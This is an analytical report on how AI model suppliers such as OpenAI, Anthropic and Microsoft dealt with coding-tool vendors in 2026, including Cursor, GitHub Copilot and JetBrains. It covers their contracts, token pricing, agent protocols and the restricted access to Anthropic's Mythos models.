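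Other losses would have mattered more. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that several of Cursor's most convenient features depend on model access through Cursor's own account and cannot be reproduced with a personal key. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models would also have disappeared from the selection Cursor manages for its users. The Auto setting could then no longer have sent requests to GPT at Cursor's expense.

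The programmer would also have had to pay OpenAI's standard API prices on top of the Cursor subscription. Someone on the $20 Pro plan who spent the whole monthly allowance on GPT would have paid $40 for the same work, but would still have had the $20 allowance to use on other companies' models. A heavy user on the $200 plan, which includes $400 of usage, would have paid up to $600.

For a business, the inconvenience would probably have been greater than the cost. It would have needed its own account with OpenAI, a way to control spending across its staff, and perhaps another legal and security review. Once those were in place, it could have tried OpenAI's Codex with little further effort.

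### Five percent of traffic and a billion dollars

Cursor said that OpenAI's models handled about 5 percent of its traffic, but press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue from Cursor at $1 billion or more.

Cursor's own annualized revenue was about $4 billion, by Amplifying's later estimate. If the company spent roughly as much on models as it earned, OpenAI handled a twentieth of the traffic and received a quarter of the money. Both figures can be right if "traffic" means requests, because most requests to a code editor are tiny. The numbers below are invented, but they show how this could work for a typical 1,000 requests:

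| | Requests | Cost per request | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion and small edits | 700 | $0.001 | $0.70 |
| Larger jobs on Claude, Grok, Composer and others | 250 | $0.12 | $30.00 |
| Larger jobs on OpenAI's models | 50 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| Total | 1,000 | | $40.70 |

OpenAI's models handle 5 percent of the requests here and account for 25 percent of the cost, although a job run on them costs only two-thirds more than a job run on other models.

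The figures are harder to reconcile if Cursor left code completion out of its count, or if it counted tokens. OpenAI's 5 percent would then have to cost more than six times as much per unit as the average of the other 95 percent. Composer is cheap enough to lower that average considerably, but the 95 percent also included Claude, which is expensive.

Timing may explain part of the difference. The $1 billion is an annualized figure and may be based on a month when Cursor's customers used GPT more. Grok 4.5 became available on every plan in July, and customers may have moved some of that work to it before OpenAI gave notice in August.

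Each figure also suited one of the two companies. A small share of traffic reassured Cursor's customers, and a large sum made OpenAI's decision look costly and therefore principled.

Neither figure shows how many customers Cursor would have lost. If nearly everyone used GPT only for an occasional second opinion, few would have left because of its withdrawal. If a twentieth of customers used nothing else, Cursor could have lost most of that group, and a business might have moved its whole staff because one team insisted on GPT. OpenAI might also have lost less than $1 billion. Some programmers would have kept paying it through their own API keys or moved to Codex, and OpenAI could have sold other customers the computing power that the rest had used.

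### Why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor

Hours after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company planned to devote more computing power to Claude in Cursor, according to a report on Euronext's website. This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's decision in 2025 to cut off Windsurf because OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it, since Cursor's buyer, SpaceX, also makes frontier models.

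The most important difference is probably that Anthropic buys computing capacity from SpaceX. Anthropic was short of capacity, so it had good reason not to antagonize a supplier. This explanation is an inference, because Brown's reported remarks did not connect the supply of Claude to the purchase of capacity. But each company now had something the other would struggle to replace quickly, and Windsurf never had such leverage over Anthropic.

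Anthropic also stood to gain from OpenAI's departure. Programmers who had used GPT in Cursor would need another model for difficult work, and Claude was the obvious choice. If they had been spending $1 billion a year, a third of that would have been worth pursuing. Brown responded quickly, which suggests that Anthropic saw the opportunity, though he may only have wanted to reassure Cursor's users that Claude was staying.

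SpaceX was also a weaker competitor in AI than OpenAI. If Anthropic was processing more than 100 times as much as xAI in the spring, it had less to fear from helping Cursor's new owner than from helping OpenAI. That could change if SpaceX's data centers and the programmers who use Cursor turn Grok into a serious rival. Anthropic would then have contributed to Grok's rise by supplying the models that kept those programmers using Cursor.

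Anthropic faced the same distillation risk as OpenAI, because Cursor handled many of Claude's answers and its new owner had admitted training on a competitor's outputs. Anthropic evidently thought the risk was acceptable, or that its contract and its position as a SpaceX customer gave it enough protection.

### The extension and the December agreement

On November 12, OpenAI extended access instead of ending it. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), published while the extension was still in force, reported that OpenAI had announced no new end date.

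On November 30 SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it kept the harness that had made Cursor popular. SpaceX also put that harness into its own command-line programming tool, which gained support for models from Anthropic, Google and several open-weight developers. SpaceX was therefore rebranding the product while trying to preserve the choice of models that had attracted Cursor's users.

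Two days later, SpaceX announced that Grok Build now offered the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra, and OpenAI confirmed the new agreement minutes afterward, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections for the use of its models and their outputs, and credited "important technical progress" by the two companies' teams.

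The companies did not describe that progress. It could mean storing OpenAI's outputs separately from SpaceXAI's training data, or giving OpenAI a way to detect suspicious patterns of use. Either would address OpenAI's concern in August that it could not rely on SpaceX's promises alone.

Cursor's customers kept the OpenAI models they already had but missed early access to Astra. OpenAI withheld it in August, and it reached the editor with the December agreement. Astra made a strong impression on programmers that autumn, when it was available in Codex but not in Cursor. Windsurf had similarly lacked Claude 4 at its launch.

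For 96 days, from the notice to the new agreement, companies choosing a programming tool could not know whether Cursor would still include GPT at the end of the year. Some may have signed with a competitor for that reason, but neither SpaceX nor OpenAI has published figures that would show whether any did.

### OpenAI's motives

OpenAI's stated reason, that it could not trust SpaceX to honor a contract, fits the course of events well. The change-of-control clause gave OpenAI leverage that would soon expire, and giving notice let it demand better terms. Truell said at the time that the two sides were talking. OpenAI then let the deadline pass and signed once it had stronger protections. It would have had no reason to grant an extension if it had been determined to get rid of Cursor.

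Neither of OpenAI's examples involved Cursor, and that weakens this explanation. Cursor had given OpenAI no cause for public complaint in nearly four years, and a change of owner does not immediately change how a company handles its suppliers' data. But Cursor was already developing models with SpaceXAI, so the people who ran the editor were working with the people who trained Grok.

The most specific form of the same concern is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Cursor's harness collects long records of models solving real programming problems, which are valuable training material for a competitor. This concern would explain withholding Astra, since a competitor would learn most from the newest and strongest model. The December agreement's emphasis on outputs also supports this explanation.

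Other parts of OpenAI's plan would have done little to prevent distillation. OpenAI left its existing models in Cursor for another 76 days, long enough to collect a great many answers. It also allowed personal keys, so answers would still have passed through Cursor's software, as they had through Windsurf's. If distillation had been OpenAI's only worry, it would probably have wanted a faster and more complete break.

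IDC argues that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and pushed the market toward tools that combine a model and a harness from the same company. OpenAI did stand to gain, since Codex had Astra for part of the autumn while Cursor didn't, but the advantage to Codex looks more like a welcome side effect than the purpose. OpenAI had kept supplying Cursor before the sale, even though Codex already competed with it. It also gave the longest notice it could, which allowed Cursor to prepare its customers, and it made Astra available to Grok Build while the model was still one of the strongest on the market.

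The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* describes the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk co-founded OpenAI, later left and sued the company, and his lawsuit failed in May 2026. OpenAI's notice named Musk three times, which is unusual in an announcement about a supply contract.

The feud is hard to separate from the question of trust because the two sides are fighting partly over alleged breaches of contract. It may well have made OpenAI quicker to suspect SpaceX than it would have been to suspect another buyer. Anthropic faced a similar risk and offered Cursor more capacity, but it also bought computing power from SpaceX and had no comparable history with Musk. Personal hostility may have played a part in August, but it did not prevent a deal in December, when the editor already carried the name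 of Musk's own model.

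## GitHub Copilot and JetBrains: two established IDE vendors

OpenAI has much less power over GitHub Copilot than it had over Cursor. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, holds a license to OpenAI's models until 2032 and has its own data centers and coding model. JetBrains, a privately held company founded in Prague, makes IntelliJ IDEA, PyCharm and other IDEs. It has no such license and no large cloud, and it trains only small models. Both companies had millions of users before language models could write useful code, so they had established products to protect as well as new ones to sell.

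### From one supplier to six

The first public version of Copilot ran on a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had adapted for programming. Copilot Chat followed in 2023, first with GPT-3.5 and later with GPT-4, according to GitHub's *Bringing developer choice to Copilot with Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In that October 2024 announcement, GitHub ended Copilot's reliance on OpenAI alone by adding Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, explaining that different models had become good at different programming tasks.

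By late November 2026, GitHub's *How model pricing works* listed 31 language models from six companies: 12 from Anthropic, 10 from OpenAI, four from Google, three from xAI, and one each from Moonshot and Microsoft. Copilot sold xAI's Grok even though xAI also owned Cursor. By September, Copilot also had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was then withholding from Cursor.

Although Microsoft owns GitHub, Copilot still has to pass a model supplier's terms on to its customers. GitHub tells customers that Anthropic keeps their prompts and outputs by default when they use Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, so that it can run safety checks. Approved businesses can have an exemption until the end of 2026, but only if they agree to use the model for internal operations. After that, they need a new Anthropic system that combines automated monitoring with customer control of the data.

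### Why request quotas failed

In June 2025, GitHub began enforcing monthly quotas of "premium requests." The $10 Pro plan included 300, and extra ones cost 4 cents each. Each model had a multiplier. A prompt to a standard model might use one request, while a prompt to Claude Opus 4 used ten, so the Pro quota covered 30 Opus 4 prompts a month.

Multipliers adjusted for a model's price but not for the length of the job. The 80-round repair described earlier cost about $3.46 in Sonnet tokens at list price, but under the quota it could count as one request, which cost a Pro subscriber about 3.3 cents. The tokens for three such jobs would have cost more than the subscriber's monthly fee.

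GitHub ran into this problem on a large scale in spring 2026. On April 10 it introduced limits on overall use and on particular models, according to GitHub's *Enforcing new limits and retiring Opus 4.6 Fast from Copilot Pro+* (2026). Ten days later it stopped accepting new subscribers to its Pro, Pro+ and Student plans. It also removed Opus from Pro and kept only the newest version, Opus 4.7, in the $39 Pro+ plan. GitHub explained that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than a month's subscription, and offered refunds to anyone who wanted to leave.

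The April changes also tightened two limits that were separate from the request quota. A session limit protected the service at busy times, and a weekly limit capped the tokens a subscriber could use. Both took account of the model's multiplier. A subscriber who reached the weekly limit could therefore have plenty of premium requests left but be unable to choose a model until the following week, though Copilot would still work with a model it selected itself.

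GitHub closed Copilot's individual plans to new subscribers for 58 days. On June 17 it announced that it would reopen sign-ups gradually (*Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening*, 2026). By then it had changed how it charged for Copilot.

### Charging for tokens

On April 27, GitHub (2026) announced that it would replace premium requests with AI Credits on June 1. A credit is worth one cent, and Copilot deducts credits for input, output and cached tokens at each model's published API rate. Code completions remain included in every paid plan. GitHub said it had absorbed much of the rising cost of long agent sessions and that the old system was "no longer sustainable."

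The monthly fees did not change, and at first each plan included credits equal in value to its fee. Light users would hardly have noticed the difference, but the 80-round repair now used 346 of a Pro subscriber's 1,000 credits, whereas before it had used a three-hundredth of the monthly quota. GitHub also removed the option to continue on a cheaper model after the quota ran out. Subscribers with annual plans could keep the request system until their plans expired, but with higher multipliers.

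The choice of model now matters a great deal to the customer. The table applies Copilot's November prices to the ten-round repair from the first section, with the same number of tokens for every model and no fee for storing text:

| Model | Cost of the repair | Repairs for $10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.88 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.55 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.26 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.15 | 66 |
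| Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | $0.02 | 536 |

Kimi K3 costs more here than Sonnet 5.5, so an open-weight model is not always cheaper. The table also leaves out failures. A model that costs 2 cents saves no money if a programmer has to spend half an hour undoing its work.

GitHub soon gave individual subscribers more usage for their money. By September, the $10 plan included $15 of credits, the $39 plan included $70, and a new $100 plan called Max included $200. Max gave $2 of usage per dollar paid, the same ratio as Cursor's Ultra plan. A Claude subscription still gave far more usage for the same money, so heavy users of Claude had good reason to buy from Anthropic.

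For June, July and August, GitHub instead gave businesses a credit allowance of $30 for each $19 Business seat and $70 for each $39 Enterprise seat. The allowance then fell to the price of the seat, a cut of 37 percent for Business and 44 percent for Enterprise.

Business customers did gain when GitHub began pooling the credits of a company's staff. Under individual quotas, the vendor benefits when light users leave part of their quota unused. With pooling, a company with 100 Business seats has $1,900 to spend each month, and one programmer can use $5 while another uses $100. Light users' unused credits now subsidize their own company's heavy users instead of GitHub's other customers.

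### What Microsoft's ownership provides

The amended agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, announced on the same day as Copilot's new billing, gives GitHub unusually secure access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft (2026), its license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032. OpenAI's products will also ship first on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. By comparison, OpenAI could cancel Cursor's contract when SpaceX bought Cursor.

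Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue under the agreement, so if it runs OpenAI's models for Copilot on its own machines, its main expense is computing. If a Copilot customer spends $100 of credits on GPT and serving the model costs Microsoft 15 percent of list price, the figure used earlier for Anthropic, Microsoft keeps $85. If the customer spends the $100 on Claude and Microsoft pays Anthropic list price, it keeps nothing. Microsoft may well have a discount from Anthropic, but in this example the discount would have to be 85 percent to make the two sales equally profitable.

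That $85 overstates the advantage when computing power is scarce. A chip can't serve a paying Azure customer while it is answering a Copilot request, and Microsoft said in July 2026 that demand for its cloud still exceeded supply. In the same week, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* that Microsoft was allocating chips to Copilot before Azure customers. Microsoft could make that choice because it owned both businesses. An independent vendor that buys from a cloud company can be put behind that company's own products.

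In April, however, the license became nonexclusive, and OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud. Copilot still has secure access to OpenAI's models, but it no longer has a special claim to be their only large distributor. It has no published right of this kind to Claude, the model family with the most entries on its menu. Microsoft owns shares in Anthropic, and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on them in the second quarter of 2026, but owning shares does not guarantee Copilot access to Claude.

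Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had the money to subsidize Copilot and access to more computing power than almost any other vendor, yet GitHub stopped accepting new individual subscribers and moved from a flat fee to charging by the token. These changes are hard to blame on a hostile supplier, and they suggest that long agent jobs would have forced most vendors to change their prices even if Anthropic and OpenAI had sold no programming tools of their own.

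### A model of its own

In June 2026, Microsoft released MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small coding model that it trained from scratch, whereas Cursor adapted Kimi. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), the training involved no distillation from other companies' models, which avoids the contractual problem of using Claude or GPT as a teacher. Microsoft trained the model for Copilot's harness, and Xu (2026), in *MAI-Code-1-Flash*, credits this approach with further gains in quality and efficiency.

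GitHub (2026) announced the August release of a second version, 1.1, at a 73 percent lower list price. Microsoft had improved it using hundreds of thousands of training environments in Copilot. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) reports that, by Microsoft's own measurements, it needed 25 percent fewer tokens per task and programmers kept a modest 4 percent more of its code. In October Microsoft let users download the model and run it without paying for tokens, though it recommended a machine with more than 120 gigabytes of memory.

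Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella told investors that the model had 3 million users in Copilot in one month that autumn (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Some of them may not have chosen it, because Microsoft had included it in Copilot's automatic setting, which picks a model for the user. The count therefore doesn't measure how many programmers preferred it to Claude or GPT.

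Microsoft wants its models to match the leading ones within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. Because its models would still trail the leading ones, Copilot will keep buying from the frontier suppliers, but it will save money by sending them fewer requests. In September, GitHub went further with an experimental system that divides a single job among several models. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* reports that the system matched or beat Claude Opus 5 in controlled tests at a lower estimated cost. Microsoft made the system broadly available in October as Copilot Fusion and advertised savings of up to 77 percent, which is a best case and not a good guide to what the average customer saves.

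Automatic selection also gives Microsoft bargaining power. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports Nadella's argument that routers make models compete for every prompt. Nadella had told investors in July that Microsoft keeps the harness, the stored context and the tools separate from any one model, so that "every model is substitutable." A supplier that raised its price could lose traffic even if no customer changed their settings.

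The drawback is that Microsoft chooses between its own models and its competitors'. In Copilot's code review, for example, GitHub selects the model for each review and bills for the tokens, but does not disclose which model it used. It estimates the average review at 25 cents, $1.50 or $10, depending on the level of effort. Customers can judge whether the comments were worth the money, but they cannot tell whether GitHub chose the best model or the one that earned Microsoft the most.

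### Whether Copilot kept its customers

CRN's *Microsoft Q4 2025* reported that Copilot had 20 million users in July 2025, and Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had 50 million a year later. GitHub explained in 2025 that the 20 million included everyone who had ever used Copilot, so the total cannot fall when people stop using it. If the 50 million was counted the same way, it includes people who tried the free plan once and people who left for Claude Code.

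The number of paying customers is a better measure. Microsoft reported 4.7 million in January 2026, 75 percent more than a year earlier. That count predates the pause in sign-ups and the new billing, but the year of growth includes some of the months when companies were reportedly leaving Copilot and Cursor for Claude Code. Copilot evidently gained more subscribers than it lost, in a market that was growing quickly.

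The change in billing did not drive businesses away at once. Nadella said in July that the number of Business and Enterprise seats had continued to grow, and that Copilot revenue "accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter." This most naturally means that revenue was more than 60 percent higher than in the previous quarter, though the new billing applied for only one of the quarter's three months. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that growing use of Copilot had weighed on profit margins, but that margins improved after the June change.

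By late October, agents on GitHub were using more than twice as many credits as when the new billing began. Investors can infer from this that customers accepted larger bills, or at least had not yet found a way to reduce them, but not how many customers there were.

Microsoft has some protection even when a programmer leaves Copilot, because GitHub stores the code that all the major agents work on. By October, agents were opening more than a third of the pull requests there. A company that moves from Copilot to Claude Code will usually keep its code on GitHub and may buy more of GitHub's other services. No other vendor in these cases has a second business that large and so closely related to its first.

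### JetBrains' credits and the reaction to them

JetBrains also has a business that does not depend on AI, because programmers pay a subscription for most of its professional editors. It sells its AI service, JetBrains AI, as an addition to these editors and includes the basic paid tier, AI Pro, in the package of all its editors. Much of the service runs on models that JetBrains pays Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to use.

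JetBrains originally gave subscribers a monthly quota without saying clearly what each unit was worth. In August 2025 it made one credit equal to one dollar, ten months before GitHub made almost the same change. AI Pro cost $10 a month and included 10 credits, while AI Ultimate cost $30 and included 35. Subscribers who ran out could buy more.

The new system was easier to understand, but many subscribers complained that a month's credits now lasted only a few days of work with an agent. Some said they would switch to Claude Code or Cursor. The arithmetic supports their complaint. If JetBrains charged Sonnet's list price, 10 credits, worth $10, would pay for 37 of the ten-round repairs but fewer than three of the 80-round ones.

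JetBrains had fewer ways to respond than GitHub. It could not run OpenAI's models under its own license or give itself priority in its own cloud. A subscriber who used all 35 credits of the Ultimate plan would cost JetBrains $35 at list price, $5 more than the subscription fee. JetBrains holds no quarterly calls with investors, so outsiders cannot tell whether the service made money or how many people canceled.

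### Junie and Mellum

JetBrains' own agent, Junie, became generally available in April 2025. Much like Claude Code, it plans a change, edits the files and runs the tests, but it can also use the detailed index that a JetBrains editor builds of a project. These editors can find every use of a function or flag a type error without using a language model. If Junie can look up an answer in the index, it doesn't have to use tokens reading through files to find it.

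This gives JetBrains something of its own to contribute, but Junie still relies on frontier models for its judgment. Each improvement in Claude or GPT improves both Junie and the model suppliers' own agents.

JetBrains reduces that dependence for one task, code completion, with Mellum, a small model it built itself. In April 2025 it published the weights of a 4-billion-parameter version under a license that permits commercial use. JetBrains trained the model from scratch on about 4 trillion tokens, which took about 20 days on 256 Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly 123,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the final run would have cost about $370,000, excluding staff and failed experiments.

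A company of JetBrains' size can afford to train a small completion model like Mellum, but nothing close to a frontier model. Completion was never the expensive part of an AI subscription, though. Mellum protects JetBrains if a supplier raises prices on many small requests, but not on the long agent jobs that use up a subscriber's balance.

### Opening the editor to other companies' agents

JetBrains then brought its suppliers' agents into its editors. In September 2025 it added an agent built on Anthropic's Agent SDK and included it in the JetBrains AI subscription, and in January 2026 it added OpenAI's Codex. Programmers could pay for Codex with JetBrains credits, an OpenAI API key or an existing ChatGPT subscription. JetBrains resells the tokens to customers who use credits, but the others pay OpenAI, and JetBrains earns only what it charges them for the editor.

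Connecting ten editors to 20 agents one pair at a time takes 200 separate connections. With a shared standard, each editor and each agent needs only one, or 30 in all. Microsoft had solved a similar problem in 2016 with the Language Server Protocol, which lets any editor use the same software for checking code in a given programming language.

Zed, a small company founded by developers of the earlier editor Atom, proposed such a standard for agents, the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), in August 2025. It launched the protocol with support for Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a terminal. JetBrains joined the effort in October. The protocol is open, so neither company can charge for it or stop a competitor from using it.

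In the usual arrangement, the editor starts the agent as a separate program on the programmer's computer. The two then exchange short structured messages. For the failing test in the first section, the main ones would be:

| Stage | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Both | Protocol version and supported features |
| New session | Editor | Project folder and any extra tools the agent may use |
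| Request | Editor | The instruction to repair the test, with the open file |
| Progress | Agent | Its plan, its comments and each action as it happens |
| File access | Agent | Requests to read or change a file |
| Permission | Agent | A question such as whether it may run the test |
| End of turn | Agent | The reason it stopped |

The editor answers the requests for files and permission. It can supply text that the programmer has typed but not yet saved, which an agent reading from the disk would miss. It displays the proposed changes in its own windows, where the programmer can accept or reject them. Because every agent sends the same kinds of messages, the editor can do this without code written specifically for Gemini, Claude Code or Codex.

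The agent contacts its model's supplier directly rather than through this connection, normally under the user's own account. The agent's maker therefore owns the harness and the user pays for the tokens, leaving the editor's maker with neither the harness nor the token bill.

In practice, "any agent" means any agent that supports the protocol or has an adapter that translates for it. Anthropic did not build ACP into Claude Code, so Zed wrote an adapter on top of the Agent SDK. An adapter can fall behind when the agent changes, and a feature that the protocol has no message for may work only in the supplier's own application.

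### What the editor gains and gives up

Hosting other companies' agents spares a vendor the usage costs that caused problems for both Cursor and Copilot. A programmer can run an agent all night without costing JetBrains anything. If a supplier withdraws its agent, the programmer can choose another in the same window and keep the editor, its shortcuts and its settings. Hosting also lets JetBrains keep customers who have already decided to pay for Claude Code. Otherwise, they would have to use it beside the editor and might eventually question whether they still needed the editor.

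A vendor that hosts outside agents in its editor can lose its own income from AI. Suppose 1,000 people each pay $10 a month for an editor, and 500 of them also buy a $30 AI plan and use $24 of tokens on average. The plan earns the vendor $3,000 a month. If all 500 cancel it because they can now bring their own agents, hosting makes up for the loss only if it keeps at least 300 customers who would otherwise have given up the editor. But if the 500 use $33 of tokens each, the plan loses $1,500 a month, and the vendor is better off without it even if hosting keeps no extra customers. The case for hosting is therefore strongest for a vendor that cannot resell tokens at a profit.

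That profit can be thin, judging by Zed's prices. When Zed moved to charging for tokens in the autumn of 2025, it added 10 percent to the suppliers' list prices. On Claude usage that costs $100 a month at list price, Zed would collect $10 before the cost of running the service, so it gives up little by letting a customer use Claude Code instead.

It is harder to put a monetary value on the control a vendor gives up. The agent's maker decides how the agent behaves, which models it uses and what a subscription covers. Zed's users learned this when Anthropic planned to limit the use of Claude subscriptions in third-party tools, a plan it paused in June 2026. Although the protocol was open and the adapter worked, Zed and JetBrains could only have responded to the change by recommending another agent.

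The agent's maker also sees most closely how programmers work. Cursor used records from its own harness to improve Composer, and Microsoft did the same with Copilot. When an editor hosts another company's harness, the editor's vendor gets the messages and the finished changes, but the harness's supplier gets every call to the model. Over time, JetBrains could therefore have less data for improving Junie, and customers could have fewer reasons to choose it.

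GitHub has tried to offer a choice of agents while keeping more of the revenue. It lists third-party agents as a preview feature of Copilot, and some Copilot subscribers can use OpenAI's Codex extension under their Copilot plan, so GitHub still does the billing. JetBrains does the same when customers pay for Claude's or OpenAI's agent with JetBrains credits. This protects the vendor's relationship with the customer, but the vendor again bears the token costs that hosting was supposed to remove.

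Microsoft even sells its own AI inside JetBrains' editors. GitHub's *MAI-Code-1-Flash available on more Copilot surfaces* (2026) lists JetBrains IDEs among the products where Copilot customers could use Microsoft's model, and in September GitHub (2026) made Copilot's full harness generally available there. A programmer can therefore pay JetBrains for the editor and GitHub for the agent, without a JetBrains AI subscription. JetBrains could have made Copilot harder to use in its products, but a programmer whose employer has bought Copilot for everyone can also use it in Visual Studio Code, which Microsoft gives away.

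## Frontier models released to selected customers or withdrawn by government order

Windsurf and Cursor missed new models because suppliers objected to who was buying the two companies, but in 2026 other vendors missed out because of what the models could do. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at breaking into software. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two newer Claude models, and Anthropic turned both off for everyone.

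### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. They were three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), two chipmakers (Nvidia and Broadcom), two security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organizations that build or maintain critical software.

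Mythos is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The same skill gave Mythos the highest scores of any model on several programming tests, so when Anthropic withheld it to keep it from hackers, it also withheld its best programming model from the makers of code editors.

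Partners could scan their own software and open-source code, and stage attacks on their own systems to find weak points. The announcement did not mention building the model into products for their customers. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per organization if divided evenly. Once the credits ran out, Mythos would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. The ten-round repair described earlier would cost about $2.20 with Mythos and 44 cents with Opus, assuming the same discount on repeated text.

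Security vendors outside the group could still build on Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best generally available model. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), published three weeks later, lists SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz among the companies embedding the model in their products, alongside CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. Some of these may have been among the unnamed 40. Vendors could use Opus 4.7 to scan code, explain flaws and suggest patches, but it automatically blocked requests that resembled high-risk hacking. This was a problem for companies that sell penetration tests, in which experts attack a client's systems with permission, though they could apply to Anthropic for verification and looser limits.

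Forrester's *Project Glasswing* puts the usual price of a penetration test at $20,000 to $120,000 and argues that clients pay it because few people can find flaws. A model that finds thousands of flaws in weeks threatens a testing firm's business whether or not the firm can use the model. Forrester concluded that Anthropic had become the most important partner for every security company, and that vendors without explicit terms were accepting "dependency without influence."

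Anthropic sells its own scanner, Claude Security, which competes with some of these vendors. In April, Claude Security also ran on Opus 4.7, so its model was no better than theirs.

### How access widened

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a clearer criterion for membership than the first announcement: a successful attack on the member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favors companies with very widely used software, and a small vendor could hardly meet it however careful it was. Members also had to meet security requirements. The security vendors Rubrik and BeyondTrust announced that month that they had joined, according to Security MEA's *Project Glasswing*.

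A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable routes some requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Companies that make code editors therefore waited 63 days after the Glasswing announcement for a model of this class that they could use for ordinary programming.

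Security vendors waited longer for Mythos 5. On August 21, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Claude Security could now scan code with the model. Partners' products would get it "soon," and other vendors could register their interest. Anthropic reasoned that the danger is greatest when a user can give the model instructions directly, and much lower when the user receives only a patch or an alert. The same reasoning applies to a vendor's scanner if it is built the same way as Anthropic's. Anthropic may have needed time to check other companies' designs, but its own product had the better model in the meantime.

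On October 6 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access. The lowest, for defensive work, is open to individuals as well as organizations. The middle level covers authorized attacks and allows up to 75 users per organization. The highest covers testing of systems such as power grids, allows up to 25 users, and involves a review in collaboration with the US government. A small testing firm can now qualify for the middle level if it has a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work.

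Approval covers only a company's own security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a separate application for each service or product a vendor offers its customers:

| Arrangement | What the customer gets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work, reviewed by the vendor's staff | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Results of defensive work, with no way to direct the model | Open to applications, if Anthropic can retain data |
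| Unconstrained product | Anything else, such as a tool that lets customers prompt the model | Not yet available |

A vendor can therefore sell a scanner built on Mythos but not a security assistant that takes free-form instructions. On some third-party platforms, customers can apply to Anthropic for verification and then use the model there. The vendor's customer then deals directly with Anthropic, as with a personal API key.

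By November the newest version, Mythos 5.2, cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is 68 percent less than the price set for Mythos Preview.

#### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI had started a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Users who passed the strictest checks could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues against centrally deciding "who gets to defend themselves" and for using objective identity checks rather than a list of chosen partners.

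For a small security firm, OpenAI's approach was easier to satisfy than Glasswing's. But OpenAI was opening up a variant of a model it already sold to everyone, while Anthropic was deciding what to do with a much stronger one. When OpenAI faced a comparable decision with Astra, it became more restrictive. It released the model broadly but at first kept its most powerful hacking abilities for trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. (It withheld Astra from Cursor altogether, because it distrusted Cursor's new owner.)

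Both suppliers treat vendors with extra caution because they don't deal directly with a vendor's users. OpenAI warned that it might limit access through third-party platforms because it could see less about who was making requests and why. Suppliers do not have this problem with their own products.

### The June directive

Anthropic received the US Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

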